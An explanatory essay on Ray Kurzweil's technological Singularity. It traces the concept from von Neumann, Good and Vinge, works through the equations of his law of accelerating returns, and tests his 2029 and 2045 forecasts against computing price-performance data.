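# Kurzweil's technological Singularity and whether AI research brings it closer

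## What Kurzweil means by the Singularity

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical future period in which technology changes so quickly and deeply that it breaks the continuity of human history. Its best-known advocate, the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, expects AI to reach human level by 2029 and the Singularity to arrive around 2045, when he thinks people will merge with AI.

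Other writers used the word "Singularity" before Kurzweil and meant different things by it, so a reader can accept one version and reject another without contradiction.

### The word before Kurzweil

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces speculation about accelerating technology to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a general "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal extraction doubled. Adams later extended the law to human thought and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

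This use of the word "singularity" goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing. In the obituary *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) paraphrased a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Human affairs as we know them could not continue beyond that point. The passage follows a remark by von Neumann that humanity might one day lose interest in science, and it does not mention intelligent machines.

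Mathematicians use "singularity" for a point where a function breaks down, as 1/x does at zero. Physicists use it for the centre of a black hole, where, in theory, density becomes infinite.

The statistician I. J. Good (1965) introduced intelligent machines to this line of thought in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He thought that human survival depended on building such a machine early. By "ultraintelligent" he meant far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could then do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. His argument depends on one machine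 passing a threshold and on the design problem getting harder no faster than the designers improve, rather than on a long-run trend in coal, transistors or anything else.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, applied the word "singularity" to intelligent machines. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reprints his recollection that he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He then wrote a short piece for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, which Vinge, in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, calls "my first in-print fling at the Singularity". In it he compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole. He also complained that nobody could write a believable story set more than a century ahead without including a nuclear war to slow progress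 enough for the world to stay intelligible. Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, gives a short history of the word that omits this piece and starts its account of Vinge with a 1986 novel.

Vinge gave a fuller statement ten years after *Omni*, at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He described four ways superhuman intelligence could arise: computers could become superhumanly intelligent, large networks could "wake up" together with their users, people could become so closely linked to computers that they counted as superhuman, or biologists could improve the human brain. In his view, von Neumann had still been thinking of normal progress. "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity," Vinge wrote. Without it, he expected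 only a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb.

### Three ideas under one name

The term kept gaining meanings, and Anders Sandberg (2009) counted nine in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. One was progress that becomes infinite in a finite time, which he said few people, if any, find plausible. He regretted that critics still dismiss the whole subject as unphysical because the name sounds mathematical. Most of what people say about the Singularity falls into three groups, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) had already distinguished: accelerating change, the intelligence explosion and the event horizon.

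Accelerating change is the claim that technology helps to produce more technology, so the last few decades are a poor guide to how much will change in the next few. A bolder version is that technological trends follow curves smooth enough to forecast when a given technology will arrive. Neither version requires machines that can outthink people.

The intelligence explosion is Good's feedback loop. Human brains have produced all technology so far, but once technology produces better minds, those minds can improve technology further. Yudkowsky compares the bold version to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Progress would then run at the speed of electronics instead of neurons, and would not necessarily follow any earlier growth curve.

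The event horizon, which Yudkowsky takes to be the original meaning, is the claim that nobody today can predict what a superhuman intelligence would do. The argument is that you would have to be as intelligent as it is, just as you must play as well as a chess computer to predict its moves. Vinge gave this as the reason for the name in a 1995 magazine interview, now in a collection of predictions at Elon University, saying that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". But the chess example is weaker than it looks, because a spectator who cannot predict any of the computer's moves can still predict that it will win.

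Yudkowsky points out that the modest forms of these ideas support one another, while the bold forms contradict one another. Suppose a forecaster extends today's growth in computing power to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI. The bold event-horizon claim implies that the forecast is worthless, because the forecaster can't predict what a far smarter mind will do, whereas the bold explosion claim implies that progress will be much faster than the forecast.

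### Where Kurzweil stands

Sandberg and Yudkowsky both class Kurzweil's view of the Singularity as accelerating change. His 2001 essay centres on a "law of accelerating returns", under which evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up because each stage supplies better tools for the next. He estimates that the rate of progress doubles about every ten years, so the twenty-first century should bring some 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. He uses "the Singularity" to mean the period when change becomes so fast that it amounts to "a rupture in the fabric of human history".

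Kurzweil also uses Good's loop to answer the objection that progress must slow down once it becomes too fast for the people who make it to keep up. He accepts this for people as they are now, but imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and working a thousand times faster. A year would be like a millennium for them, and they would spend part of it finding ways to become more intelligent still. At a million times the speed, they would make a century of progress in an hour. Both figures follow from the speed alone, and the extra intelligence would add to them. In Good's account the loop starts something new, while in Kurzweil's it keeps an existing curve of progress going past the point where human brains would have held it back.

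That curve never reaches infinity. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that growth rates "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large", and that mathematically there is no rupture. An onlooker with an unenhanced brain would still perceive one, because the steep part of the curve would seem vertical. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil repeated that "singularity" is a metaphor and that exponential growth does not imply infinity.

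Kurzweil changed his mind about whether people can foresee life after the Singularity. He ended his first book, written in the 1980s, with the prospect of machines more intelligent than people, and he found it hard to see past that point. By 2001 he thought that people can reason abstractly well enough to make meaningful statements about life afterwards. He predicted that most intelligence would be nonbiological, most experience would move into virtual reality, and civilisation would still be human.

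This last expectation depends on the merger. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, finds acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence in every careful account of the Singularity, but distinguishes two scenarios that the press routinely confuses. In one, the superintelligence is a machine and may be among the gravest threats people have faced. In the other, it is enhanced humanity, and Eden gives Kurzweil's account as the example. Kurzweil's proposed means of enhancement has changed a little over the years. In *The Singularity*, an interview he gave at 53, he described robots the size of blood cells that would travel through the capillaries and work alongside neurons. In his 2024 book, nanotechnology connects the brain to layers of virtual neurons in the cloud.

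Vinge had also listed the close linking of people and computers as a route, and thought it probably easier than pure AI. The two men differ on where everyone else would stand afterwards. In the interview, Kurzweil supposed that the machines would look like "transcendent servants" to people who declined enhancement. Vinge wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Cheaper computing does not settle this disagreement. Faster chips make powerful AI more likely whether or not anyone learns to connect it to a brain, so the merger is a separate prediction that could fail even if the rest came true.

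### Doubling, and what doubles

Kurzweil often explains exponential growth with a story about the inventor of chess. When the emperor of China offers him a reward, the inventor asks for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, and double the previous amount on each square after that. After *n* squares the board holds 2ⁿ − 1 grains. At square 32, halfway through, the total is about 4 billion grains, the yield of one large field, and the emperor is only beginning to notice. By square 64 it is about 18 million trillion, which would take rice fields covering twice the surface of the Earth, oceans included, to grow. Depending on the version of the story, the emperor goes bankrupt or the inventor is beheaded.

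By Kurzweil's count in 2001, computers had gone through slightly more than 32 doublings since the Second World War, so the world was just entering the second half of the chessboard. His other example is the internet, which grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years of the 1980s while hardly anyone outside the field noticed. A decade later it grew at the same rate, from 20 million to 80 million nodes in two years, and everyone noticed.

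Kurzweil mostly tracks price-performance, the number of calculations per second that a fixed sum of money buys. In the 2024 book he reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation, or between thirteen and fourteen doublings. Price-performance differs from compute, the usual word for the computing power that developers use to train, run or experiment with AI systems, because compute also depends on the developer's budget. A company that spends twice as much on the same chips at the same price gets twice the compute, but price-performance doesn't change.

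An exponential curve has no natural turning point, because each stretch looks like the one before it on a larger scale. Square 32 of the chessboard stands out only because people know how big a field is. Kurzweil thinks the doublings themselves come faster over time, which makes the curve steeper but still doesn't single out a year, so he has to use a threshold from outside the curve to get a date.

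### 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil told the radio programme Science Friday that in 1999 he had made two predictions for 2029, the earlier date, both about computers matching humans. The first was that a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. The second was artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Kurzweil described it as a computer being able to do basically anything a human can do. These are different standards, since a system might hold a convincing conversation and still fail at much of the work that people do.

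The Singularity comes some sixteen years later because Kurzweil sets its threshold at the scale of a whole society. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, an analysis of his 2005 book, concludes that he reached 2045 largely by extrapolating hardware and then guessing how much machine computation it would take to disrupt human society. In the interview, Kurzweil put one brain at 20 million billion calculations per second and all the brains on Earth together at about 10²⁶. He thought machine computation would pass that combined figure around 2030 and keep growing while the biological total stayed the same.

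How much enhancement counts as the Singularity is less clear. Daniel S. Smith, writing on a *Times of Israel* blog, quotes the definitions from both books. In the 2005 book, the merger expands human intelligence "by a factor of trillions", and in the 2024 book, "millions-fold". Unless the two phrases measure different things, the predicted expansion has shrunk about a millionfold while the date has stayed the same. The year 2045 therefore marks a rough order of magnitude on a curve, and no single test would show that the Singularity had arrived on time.

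Kurzweil fits both dates into a six-epoch history of the universe, which The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of* describes as a story of information organising itself out of chaos. It begins with atoms and simple chemistry after the Big Bang, followed by life, then brains capable of abstract thought, then human technology. In the fifth epoch, human and artificial intelligence merge. In the sixth, intelligence spreads from Earth and rearranges matter and energy throughout the universe to compute as well as possible. Fisher and Severini observe that Kurzweil has moved from describing a trend in computer hardware to claiming that the cosmos has a built-in purpose, and that many critics regard this as religion.

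### If the trend is a law

Kurzweil describes a process that has run since the Big Bang, so it seems that research by any particular group should hardly matter to the date of the Singularity. If one team misses a discovery, another will make it soon enough. Asked about obstacles, Kurzweil said that ethical debates are "like stones in a stream" because the water runs around them. He also said that inventing is a little like surfing because you have to catch the wave at the right time, and that most inventors fail because they are early or late.

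Yet when Google hired Kurzweil as a director of engineering in December 2012, to work on machine learning and language processing, a post on the technology forum Slashdot, *Ray Kurzweil Joins Google As Director of Engineering*, included the comment that this sounded like another way to say "quickening the singularity". That was probably half a joke, and one reader called the phrase "pretentious gibberish". But the comment assumes that the date of the Singularity can move, and that one company with the right people might move it.

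Kurzweil's own law gives some support to that assumption. By his account, each better chip or learning algorithm makes the next one easier to design, but somebody still has to design it, so the trend consists of researchers' work. It is not yet known how much sooner the Singularity would come if one group of researchers worked harder, or how much later if that group stopped.

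## The law of accelerating returns and its equations

Kurzweil explains in words how technology speeds up its own development, and he derives the shape of the curve from a short mathematical model. The model needs only basic calculus, and working through it shows which part of the acceleration he explains and which part he assumes.

### Tools, money and new methods

The law starts from the idea that each stage of evolution supplies better tools to the next. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil gives the early example of DNA, which made it possible to record the results of biological evolution, so later changes came sooner. The first cells took billions of years to develop, the new body plans of the Cambrian period tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands. Technology then took over from biology as the fastest process. Stone blades, fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years,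 but by the year 1000 a major change of method took only a century or two. His modern example is design software, which lets engineers use today's computers to design the next ones.

Kurzweil's figure of 20,000 years of progress follows from the ten-year doubling. If progress throughout each decade is counted at the rate reached by the end of that decade, the twenty-first century contains 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + ... + 1,024) = 20,460 years of progress at the 2001 rate. The same method gives his claim that 25 calendar years will bring a century of progress. The first decade contributes 20 years, the second 40, and the next five calendar years contribute 40, half of the third decade's 80. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the century brings about 14,800 years of progress, and the first hundred take 30 calendar years.

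As computing becomes more cost-effective, people find more uses for it and invest more resources in improving it. Kurzweil says this produces "a second level of exponential growth", in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

Kurzweil calls a particular method a paradigm, and he expects each one to follow an S-curve, with slow growth, then rapid growth, then a levelling off. Sandberg gives the standard equation for such a curve, dX/dt = r(K − X)X, where *X* is the level reached so far, *K* is the ceiling and *r* sets the speed. While *X* is small, *K* − *X* hardly changes and growth is nearly exponential. As *X* approaches *K*, *K* − *X* shrinks towards zero and growth slows to a stop. Kurzweil's example from nature is rabbits in Australia, which multiplied until they ran short of food and space.

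He thinks that technology as a whole escapes the rabbits' fate because engineers switch to a new paradigm when the old one nears its ceiling. Computing, by his count, has had five:

- electromechanical calculators, which the US Census used in 1890 and 1900
- relay machines, which codebreakers used in the Second World War
- vacuum-tube computers, such as the one with which the broadcaster CBS predicted Eisenhower's election
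- computers built from separate transistors, which engineers used in the first space launches
- integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip

Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the fifth paradigm of computing. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over. In *Kurzweil's Law*, a talk for the Long Now Foundation (Kurzweil, 2005), he showed similar graphs for memory, bandwidth and genome sequencing, and said that none was slowing overall because new paradigms always arise.

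A chain of S-curves can add up to an exponential. If each paradigm multiplies performance by 1,000 and lasts 20 years, performance rises a thousandfold every 20 years for as long as new paradigms keep coming, even though each curve flattens at its end. If the paradigms also get shorter, the chain grows faster than an exponential, and Kurzweil says that the time between paradigm shifts halves every decade. But his own computing example doesn't show this shortening. He dates the transistor to about 1947 and its successor, the integrated circuit, to about 1958, a gap of about eleven years, but he gives Moore's law sixty years.

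The S-curve equation doesn't imply that a new paradigm will follow the old one. Kurzweil infers that one will from the four earlier replacements in computing and from what he calls the "relatively unbounded" resources of an evolutionary process. These resources are the tools the process has already built up and the variety of its surroundings, which for technology includes human ingenuity and changing markets. He accepts that matter and energy ultimately limit computation, but he doesn't expect civilisation to approach that limit this century. Sandberg reports that the forecaster Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil replotted, thinks the whole chain of paradigms is itself an S-curve.

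### Knowledge and computing power

Kurzweil turned the first two parts of this mechanism into equations. The fullest version is in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. There, *V* is computing power (measured as price-performance), *W* is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, and *t* is time.

The model makes two assumptions. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and the rate at which people gain knowledge is proportional to computing power:

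V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Here *c₁* and *c₂* are constants, and dW/dt is the rate at which *W* changes. Putting the first equation into the second gives

dW/dt = c₁c₂W

so knowledge grows in proportion to how much of it there already is. To solve this, divide both sides by *W*. The left side is then the growth rate of *W* as a fraction of itself, which is also the rate of change of its natural logarithm, ln *W*. Since that rate is constant, ln *W* rises in a straight line, and

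W = W₀ e^(c₁c₂t)

where *W₀* is the knowledge at the start and *e* is about 2.718. This is ordinary exponential growth. *W* doubles every 0.693/(c₁c₂) years, and *V* doubles with it. If the product c₁c₂ is 0.35 per year, for instance, computing power doubles about every two years, indefinitely.

The appendix calls the first assumption conservative because separate innovations multiply each other's effects. For example, a circuit that doubles speed and an algorithm that halves the work together give a fourfold gain. If every new piece of knowledge worked like that, *V* would grow exponentially with *W*.

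In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) tried that stronger assumption. It produces an ordinary Moore's law while people add to knowledge at a steady pace. Once computers do the work, and knowledge grows in proportion to their speed, computing power becomes infinite at a definite date. Moravec considered the assumption "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect. But when he weakened it, for example by making *V* grow exponentially with the square root of *W*, computing power still became infinite. Growth slowed to an exponential only when he made *V* proportional to *W*, as Kurzweil does.

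The assumption could also be too generous. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) sets out the general equation dW/dt = kWʳ (with *A* in place of *W*), where the exponent *r* measures how strongly past progress helps further progress. When *r* = 1, the equation gives Kurzweil's exponential. If each doubling of knowledge raises computing power by only about 41 per cent, then *r* = ½ and knowledge grows roughly with the square of time, far slower than any exponential. Kurzweil's first result therefore needs returns that stay constant as knowledge accumulates.

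### Where the second exponential comes from

Kurzweil plotted 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers on a logarithmic scale. Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on such a scale, but his line curved upwards. By his account, the computing speed a fixed sum could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. The simple model can't produce this curve because its doubling time is constant.

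So he added the resources that people devote to computation, *N*, and assumed that they grow exponentially too:

N = c₃ e^(c₄t)

Knowledge now grows in proportion to the power of each machine multiplied by the resources in use:

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃ e^(c₄t) W

Write *k* for the product c₁c₂c₃ and divide by *W* as before. The growth rate of *W* is now k e^(c₄t), which is itself an exponential. Adding up that rate over time gives

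ln W = ln W₀ + (k/c₄)(e^(c₄t) − 1)

and therefore

W = W₀ exp[(k/c₄)(e^(c₄t) − 1)]

where exp[x] means *e* raised to the power *x*. The appendix prints this without the "− 1", which changes only the meaning of *W₀*. One exponential now sits in the exponent of another, which makes the growth double exponential. The doubling time shrinks steadily but never reaches zero, so *W* is finite at every date.

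The constant *c₄* sets only how fast resources grow. If it is zero, people spend the same amount every year and the equation reduces to the simple exponential. All the extra acceleration in the model therefore comes from rising spending, which the model doesn't explain. Kurzweil says that people spend more because computers have improved, but in his equations spending, *N*, depends only on time. He defends the smooth growth of *N* by arguing that after each recession, including the Great Depression, the economy returned to where it would have been anyway.

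Sandberg asks why *N* should not grow with knowledge, since a more knowledgeable world is presumably a richer one. Suppose that resources are proportional to knowledge, as Kurzweil's verbal account suggests. The growth of *W* is then proportional to *W* × *W*, and

W = W₀/(1 − bW₀t)

where *b* combines the constants. At the moment when bW₀t equals 1, the formula divides by zero and knowledge is infinite. Moravec found the same thing in 1999 when he let the number of computers grow in proportion to knowledge along with the power of each one. The feedback that Kurzweil describes in words is thus stronger than the one in his equations, and taken literally it gives the finite-time singularity that he wants to avoid.

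The 2001 essay contains an earlier version of the model, with a mistake in its algebra. From the same assumptions, it arrives at

V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc × t))^(Cd × t)

and calls this a double exponential. But raising a power to a further power multiplies the exponents, so the formula simplifies to Ca × Cb^(Cc × Cd × t²), an exponential of *t* squared. Its growth rate rises in a straight line, while the growth rate of a double exponential rises exponentially. Sandberg's review repeats the formula, simplified to exp(Ct²), and also calls it a double exponential. The 2005 appendix has the correct solution, and Kurzweil's forecasts don't depend on the mistake, because he made them with a separate curve that he fitted to the data.

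### Curves that reach infinity

The appendix also considers equations that reach infinity at a finite date. If dW/dt is proportional to *W* raised to a power *a*, this happens whenever *a* is greater than 1. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) shows that even a power slightly above 1 is enough. If *W* starts at 1 and the other constants are set to 1, *W* becomes infinite at time 1/(*a* − 1), which is time 1 for a power of 2, time 10 for a power of 1.1 and time 100 for a power of 1.01. The date moves later as the power approaches 1, and at exactly 1 *W* never becomes infinite.

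Kurzweil rejects these equations because he finds it "hard to imagine infinite knowledge, given apparently finite resources of matter and energy", and because he thinks the data match a double exponential. The first reason is weak, since a finite universe also rules out endless exponential growth, and Kurzweil still uses exponentials because they can hold for a long time before they fail. Ord allows that a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date can likewise describe a process well over many powers of ten and then fail before that date, just as exponential growth often turns out to be the start of an S-curve.

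Kurzweil offers another equation that speeds up without reaching infinity:

dW/dt = W + W ln W

He justifies the logarithm by comparison with the internet, which becomes more valuable to each user when it doubles in size, but not twice as valuable. He estimates that its value to one user grows with the logarithm of the number of users, *n*, so its total value to all users is proportional to *n* log *n*. Substituting *u* = ln *W* into the equation gives du/dt = 1 + *u*, so *u* grows exponentially and *W* = *e*^*u* grows double exponentially. In this version, the second exponential comes from knowledge itself, with no outside spending.

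Ord gives a test for whether *W* reaches infinity in a finite time under each of these equations. If *W* grows at a rate f(W), each small gain in *W* takes a time equal to the gain divided by f(W). *W* reaches infinity at a definite date if these times, added up all the way to infinite *W*, have a finite total, and never does if the total is infinite. The table applies this test to the main cases, with *W* starting at 1 and every constant set to 1.

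| Growth of knowledge | What it assumes | Solution | Time until W = 10¹⁰⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| dW/dt = W | Knowledge builds on knowledge | e^t | 230 |
| dW/dt = e^t × W | Resources also grow, on their own schedule | exp(e^t − 1) | 5.4 |
| dW/dt = W + W ln W | Knowledge has a network effect | exp(e^t − 1) | 5.4 |
| dW/dt = W² | Resources grow in proportion to knowledge | 1/(1 − t) | Just under 1, and infinite at 1 |

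The middle two rows have the same solution, so a graph of computing power over time can't show whether the second exponential comes from people spending more or from knowledge becoming more useful as it accumulates. The difference matters for whether the date of the Singularity can move, because people can decide to spend less.

The network version also needs a precise form. Moravec found that squaring the logarithm brings the infinity back, and so does raising it to any power above 1. Ord, who arrived at a similar equation before learning that Kurzweil had proposed it, thinks the equation is plausible when its two factors have different causes. For example, the number of researchers might account for *W*, and the help each gets from the others' work might account for the logarithm. He still calls the range of such equations narrow, since duplicated research or ideas that become harder to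 find could easily make growth fall outside it.

### The curve behind the forecasts

Kurzweil's forecasts use the following formula for the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

The fraction 20.40/6.00 equals 3.4. In 1900 its exponent is zero, so the factor is 1 and the formula gives 10^(6 − 11), or 10⁻⁵ calculations per second. That is one calculation every 100,000 seconds, a little more than a day. In 2000 the exponent is 1, so the factor is 3.4 and the formula gives 10^(20.4 − 11), or 10^9.4, about 2.5 billion calculations per second. For 2023, 3.4 to the power 1.23 is 4.505, so the result is 10^(27.03 − 11), or about 10¹⁶. The appendix takes 10¹⁶ calculations per second as the capacity of one human brain, so $1,000 should buy a brain's worth of computation that year. The curve reaches 10²⁶, Kurzweil's figure for all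 human brains together, around 2049.

On this curve, the doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 in 1950 and 1.2 in 2000, which agrees fairly well with the doubling times Kurzweil reports.

As Kurzweil notes, the dates are not very sensitive to the estimate for the brain, because the curve is so steep. According to the appendix, simulating every neuron and connection in detail would take about 10¹⁹ calculations per second, a thousand times the lower estimate, and the curve reaches that figure in 2031, eight years later.

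Both dates are more sensitive to the second exponential, especially the later one. If price-performance had kept doubling every 1.2 years after 2000, $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of one human brain in 2026 instead of 2023, and that of all human brains in about 2066 instead of 2049. Faster doubling, whether from rising spending or another cause, therefore brings the first date forward by three years and the second by about seventeen.

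Spending, as the model treats it, explains the curve poorly. The growth rate rises 3.4-fold in a century, so for the formula to match the solution for *W*, resources must also rise 3.4-fold, which makes *c₄* about 1.2 per cent a year. The appendix puts the resources available for computation at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005. Growth of 1.2 per cent a year would imply some $280 billion in 1900, when the machines on Kurzweil's graph were census calculators. Real spending must have grown much faster.

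The model can accommodate faster spending if extra money buys proportionally much less extra knowledge. If spending had grown by 10 per cent a year, for example, each doubling would have raised the pace of learning by only about 9 per cent. Economists who study research assume some loss of this kind, because when twice as many people work at once, they duplicate some of each other's work, but Kurzweil's equation has no term for it.

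How sharply the curve bends upward is also uncertain. This depends partly on the constant 11.00, which the values for 1900 and 2000 don't determine. Replacing 11 with 20 and adjusting the other two numbers to match gives a curve that still runs from 10⁻⁵ in 1900 to 10^9.4 in 2000. In 1950 the new curve gives about 10 calculations per second instead of 1, a small gap on a graph that covers more than fourteen powers of ten. But it reaches the capacity of one human brain in 2030 and of all human brains in about 2067.

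Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested the shape of the curve statistically. They used six long data series on storage, transmission and calculation, five of which go back to the nineteenth century, and kept only the points that set a new performance record. They could reject a simple exponential in all six because doubling times had shrunk. This supports Kurzweil's claim that progress in computing sped up over the long run.

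Nagy and colleagues then compared three kinds of accelerating curve: Kurzweil's double exponential, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and two ordinary exponentials joined at a single break. The double exponential fit slightly worse than the other two, but the differences were too small to rank the three reliably. The curves almost coincide over the years with data and diverge widely afterwards. The joined exponentials would mean that computing's growth rate changed once and then stayed constant. The economist William Nordhaus had interpreted his own figures that way, with the break around the Second World War, but Nagy and colleagues did not treat their own break points as technological revolutions.

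Kurzweil's recent account is closer to a steady exponential. In the 2024 book, he plots the best price-performance of each period from 1939 to 2023 and calls the result a "roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale, with a doubling about every sixteen months. On the 2001 curve, price-performance would have been doubling every eleven months by 2023. The first two equations, in which computing power and knowledge each depend on the other, are enough to produce a straight line on that scale, so *N* is not needed.

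## The predicted dates and how they have fared

Kurzweil predicts human-level AI by 2029. He estimates how many calculations per second a human brain performs, finds the year in which $1,000 will buy that much computing power, and argues that the software will arrive at about the same time. He dates the Singularity to 2045 by extending the growth of computing until machines far exceed all human brains combined and people can connect to them. He has revised several of the numbers since 2001 but kept both dates.

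### How much computing a brain does

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. By 2005 he had halved this to 10¹⁶, his estimate of what a computer needs to reproduce the function of every brain region without simulating each cell in detail. The 2024 book lowers the estimate to 10¹⁴, according to *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a review by a specialist in fast computer code.

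These revisions cut the estimate 200-fold, yet on Kurzweil's steep curve they move the date by only seven years, from 2024 to 2017.

Other ways of measuring the brain leave a similar margin of uncertainty. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* estimates how fast the brain passes messages between its parts, rather than how fast it calculates. TEPS, or traversed edges per second, is the number of links in a network that a computer can follow each second. The estimate runs from 0.18 × 10¹⁴ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS, a 36-fold range. No fixed rate converts TEPS into calculations per second, so the result can't confirm Kurzweil's latest figure.

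According to the reviewer, Kurzweil answers those who think 10¹⁴ is too low by saying that computers able to simulate the protein activity in every neuron will follow "soon" after. How soon depends on the doubling time. At the sixteen months Kurzweil now gives, each further thousandfold gain takes about thirteen years.

### Why a billion brains' worth

Kurzweil's argument for 2045, which AI Impacts reconstructs from his 2005 book, uses a much larger number. He projects that in the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world will spend a trillion dollars a year on computing. One year's new machines would then add 10²⁶ calculations per second, as much as all human brains together. Kurzweil doesn't call this the Singularity, because he thinks it would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough. He expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by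 the mid-2040s, and he places the Singularity then, when one year's new machines would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

AI Impacts sees no clear reason why events in the 2040s would transform society when those in the early 2030s would not. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay for the twentieth anniversary of the 2005 book, adds that Kurzweil never explains why he chose a billion times human capacity rather than a million or a trillion. That choice affects the predicted date more than any of his revisions to the brain estimate. If spending stays at a trillion dollars a year, his curve reaches a million times human capacity in about 2042, a billion times in 2049 and a trillion times in 2055.

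### What $1,000 buys

On Kurzweil's curve, $1,000 should have bought about 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2023, but *Halfway to the Singularity* points out that the data in his own 2024 book fall short of this by a factor of about a hundred. His list of record-setting machines runs from Konrad Zuse's Z2 of 1939 to the TPU v5e, a Google chip for neural networks. The last entries are less certain because Google rents these chips out and doesn't sell them, so Kurzweil had to work out an equivalent price.

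For 2025, the curve gives about 5 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Extending Kurzweil's data by two years at his own doubling time gives about 3 × 10¹⁴, roughly 180 times less.

The size of the gap depends on what counts as a calculation. A chip can do more calculations per second if it stores each number in fewer bits, which makes the numbers less precise. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999, performs about 105 trillion calculations per second with 32-bit numbers. With 4-bit numbers, which are precise enough for running many neural networks, Nvidia rates it at 3,352 trillion. Per $1,000, the curve is about 950 times higher than the first figure and about 30 times higher than the second. Nvidia's 4-bit figure includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips, and without those the gap is about 60-fold. Adjusting for inflation since 2001 would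 narrow each gap by a little under half.

The low-precision figure is fairer because Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that his projections from 2000 onwards assumed the simple calculations that neural networks perform at each connection, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. Real chips fell short of his projections even with this allowance.

The main reason is that the doubling time stopped shrinking, while the curve required it to fall to eleven months by 2023. The reviewer measured the 2024 book's chart and got 52 doublings in 80 years, or one every 18.4 months. Kurzweil also writes there that price-performance rose about 2.8 billion-fold between 1969 and 2016, or one doubling every eighteen months. Kurzweil's current figure of sixteen months would be only a slight acceleration.

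The table compares the curve with a projection that starts from 10¹⁴ calculations per second in 2023 and doubles every sixteen months.

| What $1,000 buys | Calculations per second | Year on Kurzweil's curve | Year at the actual pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| One brain, 2024 estimate | 10¹⁴ | 2017 | 2023 |
| One brain, 2005 estimate | 10¹⁶ | 2023 | 2032 |
| One brain, 2001 estimate | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2024 | 2033 |
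| One brain in full detail | 10¹⁹ | 2031 | 2045 |
| All human brains, 2005 estimate | 10²⁶ | 2049 | 2076 |

In 2005 Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy as much computing power as one human brain in 2023. Hardware fell short of that by a factor of a hundred, but he had also lowered his estimate of the computing power needed by the same factor, so by the new estimate the prediction came true. The lower estimate may well be better, but the match doesn't show that computing improved as fast as he had expected.

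Lowering the brain estimate helps much less with the later date. At 10¹⁴ calculations per second per brain, all human brains together perform 10²⁴, and at the actual pace $1,000 would buy that much in about 2067. *Halfway to the Singularity* gives a more pessimistic forecast, in which $1,000 buys at most 10¹⁹ calculations per second in 2045, and more probably 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶. Extra spending couldn't make up the difference. Even at 10¹⁹, buying a billion times the capacity of all human brains would cost roughly 100,000 times the world's annual economic output.

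### The software

Kurzweil has always said that hardware is necessary but not sufficient for human-level AI. In 2001 he expected supercomputers to match one human brain by 2010. They reached his estimate of the brain's capacity, 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, in about 2013, but human-level AI did not arrive then.

Kurzweil called reverse-engineering the brain the "most compelling scenario" for getting the software. Researchers would begin with frozen brains, cutting them into very thin slices and recording every neuron and connection. By about 2030, billions of the tiny robots he also proposed for enhancing the brain would scan a living brain from inside and send the data out by radio. Engineers would then work out each region's method of computing and build an efficient version of it. His example was Lloyd Watts's software model of the auditory system, which could locate and identify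 sounds and had many of the properties of human hearing.

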